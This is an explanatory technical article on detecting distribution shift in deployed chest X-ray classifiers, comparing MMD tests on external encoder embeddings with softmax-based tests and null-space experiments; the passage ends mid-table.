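# Monitoring a deployed model for distribution shift with a different model's embeddings

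## What does a shift monitor compare, and in whose representation?

Distribution shift is a change in the data that a machine-learning model receives after deployment. A shift monitor looks for this change by comparing a reference sample of inputs, which represents the validation data, with a recent sample from live use. The monitor does not need the correct answers for the recent inputs, and those answers often arrive late or not at all. Comparing raw images works badly because two-sample tests, which assess whether two samples come from the same distribution, lose power as the number of dimensions grows. A neural network therefore first condenses each image into a much shorter vector of numbers, called an embedding, and the test compares these vectors. The network may be part of the monitored model or a different network.

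Suppose a hospital buys a chest X-ray classifier from a vendor. For each image, the classifier returns a probability for "normal", "pneumonia" and "other finding". Staff learn how often it was right only months later, after reviewing reports and follow-up visits. In the meantime, the hospital passes every incoming image through a second network, a general-purpose encoder that another group trained on unrelated pictures. Once a week, the hospital tests whether the new embeddings still resemble those of the reference images. An alarm could mean that the classifier has started to miss pneumonia, or only that the radiology department has replaced a scanner and the classifier still handles the new images well.

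### Three places to run the test

The vendor's classifier is the deployed model, the one whose errors matter. Like most image classifiers it has two parts. A deep stack of layers turns an image $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, the model's own features. A final linear layer, the head, turns that vector into one raw score per class (a logit), and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

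$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W e(x) + b).$$

The second network, the monitoring encoder, produces an embedding $g(x)$ that the deployed model does not use in its predictions. A two-sample test can run on these external embeddings $g(x)$, the deployed model's own features $e(x)$, or its softmax outputs $f(x)$.

Published work on "embedding drift" freely mixes external embeddings with the deployed model's own features. For example, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) takes its embeddings from the deployed classifier itself, while *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) runs one test on both the embeddings of several external encoders and the deployed model's own features. A good result for $e(x)$ is not evidence that the same test would work on $g(x)$.

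All three vectors depend on the image alone, so if the distribution of any of them has changed, the distribution of images must have changed too. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, apply this reasoning to text. They plotted embeddings of two sets of tweets from six pretrained language models and judged by eye, without a formal test, that the sets separated in five of the six. However, the images can also change with little or no change in the vectors, because a network maps many different images to the same or nearly the same vector. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, acknowledge this, though they speculate that such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely" when nobody constructs them on purpose.

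### Kinds of shift

Write $p$ for the reference distribution, $q$ for the live one, and $y$ for the correct label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $x$ changes, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but $p(y|x)$ stays fixed, so a given image would still have the same correct diagnosis. A new scanner is the usual example. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives another, a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones.

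Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in class frequencies, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, while the appearance of each class, $p(x|y)$, stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray. The same X-ray then implies a higher probability of pneumonia. Suppose a shadow is 100 times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. It implies a 9% chance of pneumonia when prevalence is 0.1%, and an 84% chance when prevalence is 5%.

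In their preprint, Roschewitz and colleagues wrongly say that prevalence shift preserves $P(Y|X)$. If $P(Y|X)$ is fixed, class frequencies can change only if the distribution of images changes, so every prevalence shift would also be a covariate shift. The version they later published at the MICCAI conference correctly gives $P(X|Y)$ instead.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y|x)$. Guan and colleagues mention revised clinical guidelines, under which a patient with the same data can receive a different label. If $p(x)$ does not change, no test on $g(x)$, $e(x)$ or $f(x)$ can detect the shift at any sample size, because their distributions do not change either.

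### The MMD permutation test

The standard test for embeddings uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap that any function from a certain class of smooth functions can produce between its average over one distribution and its average over the other. Computing it takes only a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

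$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For $m$ reference embeddings $z_i$ and $n$ recent ones $z'_j$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z'_i, z'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z'_j).$$

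The estimate of squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the recent sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. When both samples come from the same distribution, these terms roughly cancel, and the estimate can be negative. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee applies to the distributions of embeddings, and extends to the images only as far as the encoder preserves the differences between them.

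The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. Most teams use the median heuristic, which *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) defines as setting $\gamma^2$ to the median squared distance between all pairs of points. Half the pairs then have a similarity above $1/e$, about 0.37. As printed, the kernel of Rabanser and colleagues instead divides the squared distance by the unsquared median distance, so rescaling the embeddings changes the test. The heuristic is a convenient default, but *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) describes choosing the bandwidth to maximize test power as more principled. The median rule sets $\gamma^2$ to roughly twice the total variance of the embeddings, so a few high-variance directions in the encoder can set the scale for all the others.

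To decide whether the MMD warrants an alarm, the monitor pools the two samples, then repeatedly shuffles them, splits them into groups of $m$ and $n$, and recomputes the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the observed one. If 12 shuffles in 1,000 reach it, $p$ is about 0.012, and a monitor with a significance level of 0.05 raises an alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* uses a variant for live streams that sets the alarm threshold from 1,000 permutations of the reference embeddings and keeps a sliding window of recent ones.

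In their chest X-ray experiments, Roschewitz and colleagues typically compare 2,000 reference images with 100 to 1,000 recent ones, after projecting each embedding onto the first 32 principal components (the directions of greatest variance). With 500 recent images, there are about 3.1 million pairs among the 2,500 images. For mammography, they shuffle whole exams, because the four images in each exam resemble each other and shuffling them individually would inflate the false-alarm rate.

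### The softmax test

Lipton and colleagues designed the test on the deployed model's outputs to detect prevalence shift, and called it black-box shift detection (BBSD). If the appearance of each class stays the same, a fixed classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate, so the mix of predictions can change only when the mix of classes does. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of everyone else. At a prevalence of 4% it flags 12.8% of patients, and at 20% it flags 24%. The reasoning also holds for inaccurate classifiers, provided that every class in the live data also occurs in the reference data and that the confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes) is invertible. For two classes, invertibility only requires that the classifier flag sick and healthy patients at different rates. On handwritten digits, with half of one class removed from the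 reference data, BBSD had more power than a kernel test on the images.

Rabanser and colleagues gave the test its now usual form and found that it also detects many shifts that violate the original assumption. The monitor collects the softmax probabilities for both samples and runs a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for each class. The KS statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, here those of the class's predicted probability in the reference sample and in the recent one. Testing $K$ classes gives $K$ chances of a false alarm, so the monitor applies the Bonferroni correction, raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$.

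Suppose the hospital has 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones. The large-sample formula that Gretton and colleagues reproduce for the KS test multiplies $D$ by $\sqrt{mn/(m+n)}$, which here is exactly 20, and for values of this size the p-value is very nearly $2e^{-2(20D)^2}$. One invented week might look like this:

| Class | Largest gap $D$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.060 | 0.112 |
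| Pneumonia | 0.085 | 0.006 |
| Other finding | 0.070 | 0.040 |

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the corrected threshold is $0.05/3 \approx 0.017$. The p-value for pneumonia is below it, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the pneumonia gap had been 0.075, its p-value would have been 0.022 and the monitor would not have raised an alarm, even though two of the three classes would have been significant without the correction.

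### Harm, alarm and silence

Neither procedure measures errors. To say whether a shift does harm, a hospital has to name a performance measure and a margin. Guan and colleagues count a model as degraded when

$$m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_{\mathrm{val}}) - \delta_m,$$

where $m$ is now the chosen metric, $D_t$ the labelled data from period $t$, $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ the validation data and $\delta_m$ the tolerated drop. A shift that pushes the model past the margin is harmful, and any other shift is benign.

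Whether a shift counts as benign depends on the metric. In the pneumonia example, the rise in prevalence from 4% to 20% lowers accuracy from 89.6% to 88.0%, which is within a two-point margin, but raises the share of flagged patients who really have pneumonia from 25% to 67%. With enough images, the softmax test would still raise an alarm. Guan and colleagues also cite a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury, which continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before while their predicted probabilities drifted away from actual event rates. That shift would seem benign to a hospital that tracks only the ranking, but not to one that acts on the probabilities.

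Crossing the monitor's decision with the state of the deployed model gives four outcomes:

| | Performance falls past the margin | Performance stays within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Staff can act before the labels arrive | Staff investigate a model that still works |
| **Silence** | Errors accumulate until the labels arrive | Nothing needs doing |

The significance level limits alarms in the right-hand column only when nothing has changed, and at 0.05 a weekly test would still produce two or three of these a year. It doesn't limit alarms over real but benign shifts. The test is statistically correct to detect these shifts, and it does so more often with larger samples. An alarm in the left-hand column also doesn't prove that the monitor found the cause of the classifier's errors. For example, a new scanner can trigger the test in the same month that a new guideline makes the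 classifier's answers wrong.

### Why teams use an external encoder

Hospitals often cannot access a deployed model's own features, though these seem the natural place to test if the model's errors are what matter. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) is motivated by this problem, since commercial products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes to the hospitals that run them. It uses an ensemble of separate networks to check individual brain scans rather than test for a change in distribution, but the reason for monitoring from outside is the same. Some products return only a yes or no, so the softmax test has no probabilities to use. That leaves a chi-squared test on counts of predicted classes, which was a weaker detector in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues.

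Cost and convenience also favor a separate encoder. A hospital may run many products, each with its own internals and release schedule. One encoder gives one embedding per image, which can be used to monitor every product that reads that kind of image, and the reference embeddings remain usable after a vendor updates its product. The infrastructure for this exists. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that logs the inputs and outputs of every inference so that staff can monitor input drift continuously. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), from Microsoft and Massachusetts General Hospital, presents a monitoring framework built for scale. The hospital also doesn't have to train the encoder itself. Roschewitz and colleagues got strong results on medical images with a self-supervised encoder, trained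 without task labels and only on everyday photographs.

They also give a statistical reason for using an encoder other than the deployed model. They argue that training for a diagnosis favours features that help with that diagnosis, whereas a self-supervised encoder summarises the image more generally and so retains traces of the scanner and the acquisition protocol. In their experiments, such encoders detected scanner changes that the softmax test mostly missed. This is an advantage for a hospital that wants to detect every change in its imaging equipment. But because the vendor's model had no part in producing the embeddings, they can't show which of those changes alter its predictions.

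## Why can the encoder and the deployed model disagree about a shift?

A shift changes how often each kind of image reaches the deployed model. It does harm when the images the model gets wrong become more common. An external encoder doesn't affect which images those are, so the error rate can stay the same when the distribution of the encoder's embeddings changes a lot, or double when it barely changes.

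### The change in risk

Let $\ell(x)$ be the deployed model's expected loss on image $x$, averaged over the labels that such an image could have. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, $\ell(x)$ is the probability that the model is wrong on $x$. The model's risk is the average of $\ell(x)$ over all images, which with this loss is simply its error rate. Covariate shift leaves $p(y|x)$ alone, so $\ell$ stays the same and only the weights on the images change:

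$$R_q - R_p = \sum_x \ell(x)\,\bigl(q(x) - p(x)\bigr).$$

For continuous images, an integral replaces the sum. Both distributions sum to one, so the differences $q(x) - p(x)$ sum to zero, and adding a constant to $\ell$ doesn't change the result. So a model that errs equally often on every kind of image can't lose accuracy under any covariate shift.

A test on embeddings has less to work with, because it pools all the images that share an embedding. Write $P_g(z)$ and $Q_g(z)$ for how often the embedding $z$ occurs in the reference and live data, and $L_p(z)$ and $L_q(z)$ for the model's average loss on the images behind it. The change in risk then splits exactly in two:

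$$R_q - R_p = \sum_z L_p(z)\,\bigl(Q_g(z) - P_g(z)\bigr) + \sum_z Q_g(z)\,\bigl(L_q(z) - L_p(z)\bigr).$$

The first sum comes from embeddings becoming more or less common, which a test can detect. The second comes from a change in the mix of images that share an embedding, which no test on $g(x)$ can detect at any sample size. An alarm requires only that $Q_g$ differ from $P_g$, and the first sum can still be zero when they differ, either because the model's loss is the same at every embedding or because the changes at some embeddings cancel those at others.

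### An example with two attributes

In a simplified example, the hospital's images differ only in the scanner that took them and the contrast of the lesion, which are independent. The encoder's embedding depends only on the scanner. The deployed model's output depends only on contrast, and the model is wrong on 35% of low-contrast images and 5% of the rest. In the reference data, half the images come from a new scanner and 10% have low contrast, so the error rate is $0.1 \times 35\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 8\%$.

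| | New scanner | Low contrast | Error rate | Encoder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 10% | 8% | |
| March | 90% | 10% | 8% | Alarm |
| June | 50% | 40% | 17% | Silence |

In March, the hospital sends most of its patients to the new scanner. With 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones, the 40-point change in scanner share is 16 times its standard error, so an alarm is practically certain. The model's errors don't depend on the scanner, so its error rate stays at 8%. In June, patients are again split evenly between the scanners, but many more of them have low-contrast lesions. The error rate rises to $0.4 \times 35\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 17\%$. The distribution of embeddings is the same as in the reference images, so the encoder test raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate of 5%.

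The softmax test gives the opposite result in both months. It raises no alarm in March because the model's outputs don't depend on the scanner. In June it raises an alarm if the model's probabilities for low-contrast images differ from those for other images.

Real encoders aren't this selective. Most would retain some trace of contrast, so the June shift would change the embeddings slightly, and a test would need more images to detect it. But a monitor can fail even without the perfectly invisible shift that Rabanser and colleagues thought so unlikely, if the harmful part of an ordinary shift has only a small effect on the embeddings.

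Whether scanner and contrast are independent also matters. Suppose instead that 18% of images from the old scanner and 2% from the new one have low contrast, so the average is still 10%. The model's error rate is then 10.4% on the old scanner and 5.6% on the new. A move to 90% new-scanner images lowers the overall error rate to 6.1%, and a move to 10% raises it to 9.9%. The MMD is the same in both cases because the scanner share moves by 40 points either way, so the test shows the size of the shift but not whether the error rate rose or fell.

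### The mistake region

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, reach the same conclusion for prior-fitted networks, which are models for tabular data that take a labelled table as context and classify new rows without retraining. They start from the mistake region $M$, the set of input–label pairs on which the model is wrong. With $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, the drop in accuracy is

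$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(r(x,y) - 1)\,\mathbb{1}_M(x,y)\bigr] = Q(M) - P(M).$$

A shift among the cases that the model gets right changes its error rate only if it moves probability into or out of the mistake region $M$. In the example, $M$ holds 8% of cases in the reference data, 8% in March and 17% in June.

Under covariate shift, the ratio $r$ depends only on $x$, and averaging over the labels turns this formula into the risk identity above. The version with pairs is more general because it also holds when the relationship between inputs and labels changes. But it is harder to use because the mistake region depends on the labels. A hospital can find this region in its labelled reference data, but it can't tell which unlabelled live images fall inside it.

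Nguyen and colleagues also prove that accuracy can't change by more than twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The factor of two is unnecessary, because a model error is an event and its probability therefore can't change by more than the distance. Even this tighter bound is usually far from the true change, because most of a real shift takes place among cases that the model handles well. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two shifts of equal total variation distance, one of which moves cases into the region where the model makes mistakes and the other out of it. Their monitoring statistic has the same value for both.

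That monitor works on the deployed model and uses no external encoder. It briefly retrains the model's final layers to change its predictions on a new batch while still fitting a labelled reference set. The monitor raises an alarm if the reference loss ends up unusually low, which is taken to mean that the new batch occupies a different part of the feature space. In a two-dimensional simulation, Nguyen and colleagues moved the inputs along the boundary between the classes, which doesn't affect accuracy. The monitor barely responded to a move of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1. It also raised alarms on several real tabular datasets where accuracy held up.

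Their formula shows that a test which responds to every change in the features will respond to harmless ones. It doesn't fully support their stronger conclusion that no monitor in feature space can be perfectly calibrated to harm. If $\ell(x)$ were a known function of the features, a monitor could average it over the live inputs and, under covariate shift, obtain the new risk directly.

### When a small MMD limits the damage

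An embedding test does constrain the deployed model's risk under one condition. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) derive this condition in *TRACE*, as part of a method for deciding whether to replace a model with an updated one. They assume covariate shift and an expected loss that depends on the image only through the embedding, so that $\ell(x) = u(g(x))$ for some function $u$.

They also require $u$ to belong to the function space of the kernel. Each kernel defines such a space, whose members are weighted sums of the kernel's similarity curves and limits of such sums. Every function in it has a norm $\lVert u\rVert$, which is larger for functions with large values or steep changes. The smooth functions that define the MMD are those of norm at most 1. The rescaled function $v = u/\lVert u\rVert$ has norm 1, so its gap can't exceed the MMD, and therefore

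$$|R_q - R_p| = \lVert u\rVert\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q\,v(g(x)) - \mathbb{E}_p\,v(g(x))\bigr| \le \lVert u\rVert \cdot \mathrm{MMD}.$$

The MMD here is the square root of what the usual estimator returns. If $u$ is zero everywhere, the model never errs and there is nothing to prove.

The inequality is a ceiling on the damage, so a large MMD doesn't imply any damage at all. March is a case in point. A small MMD is reassuring only if a suitable $u$ exists and its norm is modest, and both conditions are demanding. If two images have the same embedding but different expected losses, no function of the embedding can equal $\ell$ on both. If their embeddings are merely close, $u$ has to be steep. With a Gaussian kernel,

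$$|u(z) - u(z')| \le \lVert u\rVert \sqrt{2 - 2k(z,z')}.$$

If two images have expected losses of 5% and 35%, and the kernel similarity of their embeddings is 0.99, the norm must be at least 2.1. At a similarity of 0.9999, it must be at least 21. An encoder that places easy and hard cases very close together therefore makes the ceiling useless, even though a good $u$ may exist.

Sample size adds to the difficulty. With a norm of 2.1, the MMD must be below about 0.009 to guarantee that the error rate has moved by less than two points. But if the average similarity between two images is 0.4, sampling noise alone would typically put 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones about 0.04 apart, even if both samples came from the same distribution. Reducing the noise to 0.009 would require more than 13,000 images in each sample. A test that raises no alarm is therefore far from showing that the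 true MMD is small enough.

Nobody knows $u$ in advance, so Anjidani and colleagues estimate its norm. Their vision experiments use an external encoder, a frozen ResNet-50 trained to classify everyday photographs. They use kernel ridge regression on labelled held-out images to fit a smooth function that predicts the deployed model's loss from the embedding, then take the norm of that function as their estimate. They note that this estimate isn't a certified upper bound.

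The estimate can fail in a particularly misleading way. When the embeddings carry no information about the loss, the regression returns a nearly flat function, and a flat function at a low error rate has a small norm. In the example it would predict 8% for both scanners. In June the MMD is zero, so the estimated ceiling on the damage would also be zero while the error rate rose by nine points. To be safe, a team has to count the error of the fit as well. If $u(g(x))$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\ell(x)$ for every image, the ceiling becomes

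$$|R_q - R_p| \le \lVert u\rVert \cdot \mathrm{MMD} + 2\varepsilon.$$

For the flat fit, $\varepsilon$ is 27 points, the gap between the predicted 8% and the 35% error rate on low-contrast images, so the corrected ceiling rules out very little.

The experiments in *TRACE* offer limited support for the embedding term. In one, Anjidani and colleagues scored 20 candidate updates to an image classifier, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how much each update hurt performance on the original data. But the score measures shift with a different distance, based on optimal transport, and adds a term for how much the old and new models' outputs differ. All 20 candidates were fine-tuned on the same collection of sketches, so the distance between embeddings probably varied little among them and can't have contributed much to the ranking.

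The bound also applies only to a fixed model. In another experiment, Anjidani and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on paintings chosen to reduce the MMD. As the number of labelled paintings grew from 50 to 250, the MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in loss on the original photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48 because the fine-tuning had altered the model. A hospital has the same problem whenever its vendor updates the model. The reference embeddings are still valid, but $\ell$ is a different function, so a norm estimated for the old version no longer applies.

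### What the deployed model's own features guarantee

The deployed model's own features, $e(x)$, don't have the encoder's problem with outputs. The head computes the softmax probabilities $f(x)$ from $e(x)$ alone, so any shift that changes the distribution of $f(x)$ must also change the distribution of $e(x)$. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD between the reference and live features is then above zero, and the probability that the test detects the shift approaches one as both samples grow. This argument doesn't apply to an external embedding $g(x)$, because the deployed model's outputs are not in general a function of it, so a test on $g(x)$ can miss a shift that a softmax test detects, as in June.

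The guarantee holds only for the full feature vector. Many teams first project the features onto a few dozen principal components, and the outputs are generally not a function of those components. If the head relies on a direction in which the features vary little, the projection may discard a shift that changes the outputs.

However, the deployed model's features can change while its outputs stay the same, because the head usually ignores most directions in feature space. A test on the model's own features can therefore also raise an alarm in March, if those features retain some information about the scanner that the head doesn't use. An experiment can remove the directions the head uses and measure how much of a detected shift remains.

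A shift can also cause harm without changing the distribution of the deployed model's own features or outputs. Suppose the classifier never learned to recognise a rare form of pneumonia and maps it to the same features as clear lungs. Half of all images have these features, and 4% of that half are missed cases, which adds two percentage points to the error rate. If the share of missed cases rises to 12% and half of all images still have these features, the error rate rises by four points, but $e(x)$ and $f(x)$ have the same distributions as before. An external encoder that separates the rare pneumonia from clear lungs could detect this shift, but no test on the deployed model's own representation could. The mismatch between encoder and model can therefore help the hospital, but only when the encoder retains a medically important distinction that the model lost.

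### Why a test on features can still miss a shift in the outputs

The ranking of the deployed model's own features above its softmax outputs can reverse when only a few hundred images are available. For example, a two-class model might have 2,048 independent features with equal variance and a head that uses only one of them. If a shift moves that feature's mean by 0.2 standard deviations, a test on the softmax outputs detects the shift more than half the time with 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones. With the same images, an MMD test on all 2,048 features, using the usual median bandwidth, raises an alarm only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has changed. The other 2,047 features add noise to the statistic but no signal.

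Real features are correlated and differ in variance, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller and the handicap is less extreme. With 32 features instead of 2,048, the same calculation gives the MMD test a detection rate of roughly one half. This is the reason to use principal components, but it applies only if the projection preserves the relevant direction.

Lipton and colleagues give the same reason for testing predictions instead of images. A classifier compresses each image into very few numbers, which can be the right ones for detecting a shift in class frequencies. On handwritten digits, their test came close to an idealised test that had access to the true labels, and it became more powerful as the classifier improved. But if the hospital wants to know about the scanner in March, the same compression is a disadvantage.

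### When the labels change

Under prevalence shift the risk identity needs a different form, because $p(y|x)$ changes and $\ell(x)$ changes with it. The appearance of each class stays fixed, so the model's error rate within each class, $\epsilon_y$, stays fixed too, and

$$R_q - R_p = \sum_y \epsilon_y\,\bigl(q(y) - p(y)\bigr).$$

This explains why accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the earlier pneumonia example, where the classifier errs on 20% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones and prevalence rises by 16 points. If the two error rates were equal, a change in prevalence would not alter the overall error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) illustrate a benign shift of this kind in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They use two round clusters of points, one per class, with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls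 from 70% to 30%. A classifier that divides the plane halfway between the centres errs on 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate is 2.3% both before and after the shift.

The softmax test would still raise an alarm there, given enough data. Lipton and colleagues prove a guarantee for it that covers every prevalence shift, harmful or not. An encoder test has a comparable guarantee only if the classes' embedding distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, the distributions only have to differ. If an encoder's embeddings have the same distribution for pneumonia and for clear lungs, a test on them can't detect a pneumonia outbreak.

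Concept shift on unchanged images defeats every one of these tests. If $q(x) = p(x)$ and only the correct labels change, the change in risk is

$$R_q - R_p = \sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(\ell_q(x) - \ell_p(x)\bigr),$$

where $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$ are the expected losses under the old and new labels. Say that a revised guideline changes the correct diagnosis for 6% of images, all of which the classifier used to get right. If it gives the same answers as before, its error rate goes from 8% to 14%. A test at the 5% level still raises an alarm only 5% of the time, whether the hospital collects 500 images or 500,000. A better encoder would not help, since the evidence of the change isn't in the images.

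The hospital needs labels to find such a shift. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas computes an upper confidence bound on the model's risk in the reference data and a lower confidence bound on its risk in the live data, and updates the lower bound as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the cases are independent and the loss is bounded, the hospital can check after every new label and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. The method makes no assumption about whether the images, the prevalence or the diagnostic criteria have changed, but it can't raise an alarm until enough of the diagnoses have come back.

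## Can an experiment separate a detectable change from one that affects the model?

A feature test can detect a change without showing whether it affected the deployed model's outputs. An experimenter can find out what sets off a monitor by making some artificial changes that leave every output unchanged and others that shift the outputs by a chosen amount. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made both kinds of change for chest X-ray classifiers and compared them with ordinary image alterations, such as blur and rotation. Their tests used the deployed models' own features and no external encoder.

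### Changes that the head ignores

The head computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the vector of the model's own features, written $e(x)$ earlier, and $W$ has one row of weights per output. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the features changes the logits by $W\delta$. If $W\delta = 0$, the logits stay the same, and so do the probabilities and every decision based on them. Such vectors form the null space of $W$. With 1,024 features and five outputs, the null space has at least 1,019 dimensions, because each output removes at most one dimension.

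To turn any direction $v$ into a task-null change, Badea's team subtracted the part of it that the head responds to:

$$v_{\mathrm{null}} = v - W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} W v.$$

The symbol $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever no output's weights are a weighted sum of the others'. The opposite construction, a task-aligned change, is the shortest change in the features that shifts the logits by a chosen vector $d$:

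$$\Delta h = W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} d.$$

Suppose a model has two features and one output, with $W = (2, 1)$ and $b = -8$. An image with features $(4, 1)$ has the logit $8 + 1 - 8 = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Let $v = (1, 3)$. Then $Wv = 5$ and $WW^\top = 5$, so the part to subtract is $(2, 1)$, and the task-null change is $(-1, 2)$. Adding it gives the features $(3, 3)$, and the logit is still $6 + 3 - 8 = 1$. To raise the logit by 0.5, the task-aligned formula gives $\Delta h = (0.2, 0.1)$. The features become $(4.2, 1.1)$, the logit 1.5 and the probability 82%. The task-aligned change is a tenth as long as the task-null change, so a test based on distances between features could easily detect the harmless task-null change and miss the one that raises the probability by nine points.

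Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, had already used this projection to flag individual unusual images. They showed that a null-space component of any size leaves a network's output unchanged. There is also evidence that such components carry information about where images come from. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split image classifiers' own features into a part that strongly affects the output and a part that barely does. The second part distinguished very unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the full features did. They attribute this to training having little effect on directions that the head ignores. Their results concern single images, but a two-sample test on the same features would respond to the same information.

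### Two classifiers and 30 altered conditions

The deployed models were two public versions of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, one trained on the CheXpert chest X-ray collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Each produces 1,024 features of its own and a separate probability for each finding. Badea and colleagues analysed five findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, consolidation and edema. The test images came from ChestMNIST, a public set drawn from a third collection. They used 4,000 images to recalibrate the probabilities and set decision thresholds, 2,000 as the reference and another 2,000 as the live data.

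They then altered the live images in 30 ways, using ten families of alteration at three severities each: brightness, contrast, gamma, noise, blur, rotation, lower resolution, a blocked-out centre, darkened edges, and a mixture of brightness, blur and noise. Rotations ranged from 3 to 12 degrees, and the blocked-out area from 5% to 20% of the image. With two models, there were 60 cases. The patients and their diagnoses were the same in every case, so the experiment contains no prevalence shift. Badea and colleagues don't claim that the alterations reproduce those of any real scanner.

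The feature test reduced the 1,024 features to 64 principal components, rescaled them to equal variance, and computed an approximate MMD. The logit test rescaled the five logits in the same way and computed the same statistic. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 live ones and used 999 permutations, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.001. On unaltered images, both tests raised alarms in one or two of every 30 comparisons per model, about the rate expected at the 5% significance level.

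Neither classifier reached the average AUC of 0.75 that the team had set in advance as the minimum for these images. The two models scored 0.733 and 0.714, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it. The protocol didn't cover the case of both failing, so the team kept both and disclosed the decision. A model's accuracy doesn't affect the algebra of the null space, but it may affect the relation between shift and harm, because a model that already ranks patients poorly has less accuracy to lose.

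### Alarms with no effect on the outputs

To make the task-null changes, the team took the direction in which the reference features vary most, removed the part that the head uses, and added the rest to every image's features at three sizes. Their first version protected only the five outputs under study. A stricter version, added after the main analysis, protected all 18 outputs of the released models. Seven of those outputs are inactive, with weights so close to zero that the output is practically constant, so only the other 11 constrain the null space.

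The feature test raised an alarm for all six task-null changes (three sizes in each of two models), and the logit test raised none. No output moved by more than $5 \times 10^{-14}$, so the logit test had nothing to detect, and its result could be expected without an experiment. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise no alarm in six independent tests about 74% of the time.

The result for the feature test is more informative, because the changes were of realistic size. Within each model, their MMDs fell between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those from the 30 image alterations, so they were fairly large but within the range that the altered images produced. The choice of direction also made no difference. The team repeated the five-output version along four different principal components and a random direction, and all 30 tests gave the minimum p-value.

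For the altered images, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. Loosening the significance level from 0.05 to 0.10 raised the logit test's rate only to 53%. Severity made little difference to the logit test, which detected 45% of the mildest alterations and 55% of the strongest.

This gap doesn't prove that the extra alarms were irrelevant to the classifier, since an altered image can change the features both inside and outside the null space. Badea and colleagues split each image's feature change as in the two-feature example, where $v = (1, 3)$ has a squared length of 10, half of it in the part that the head uses. For a typical alteration, about 13% of the squared length lay in the five directions that affect the logits and 87% in the null space. A change in a random direction would have only 0.5% in those five, so the alterations' share was some 26 to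 28 times what chance would give. Even so, most of the feature change had no effect on the five findings. The model's other outputs may have responded to some of that 87%, because this analysis covered only the five.

### A second pair of networks

The team repeated the experiment with two small networks, ConvNeXtV2-Atto, which is purely convolutional, and MobileViT-XS, which combines convolutions with a transformer. Both were pretrained on everyday photographs. The team left them unchanged and used 78,468 chest X-rays to train only a linear head for the five findings. The classifiers had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772, so any result that appears with both pairs of networks can't be due to the first pair's low accuracy. The team designed this part after the main analysis and used the same reference and live images, so it tests whether the results depend on the network but not whether they depend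 on the hospital.

| | DenseNet-121 pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Task-null changes, feature test | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
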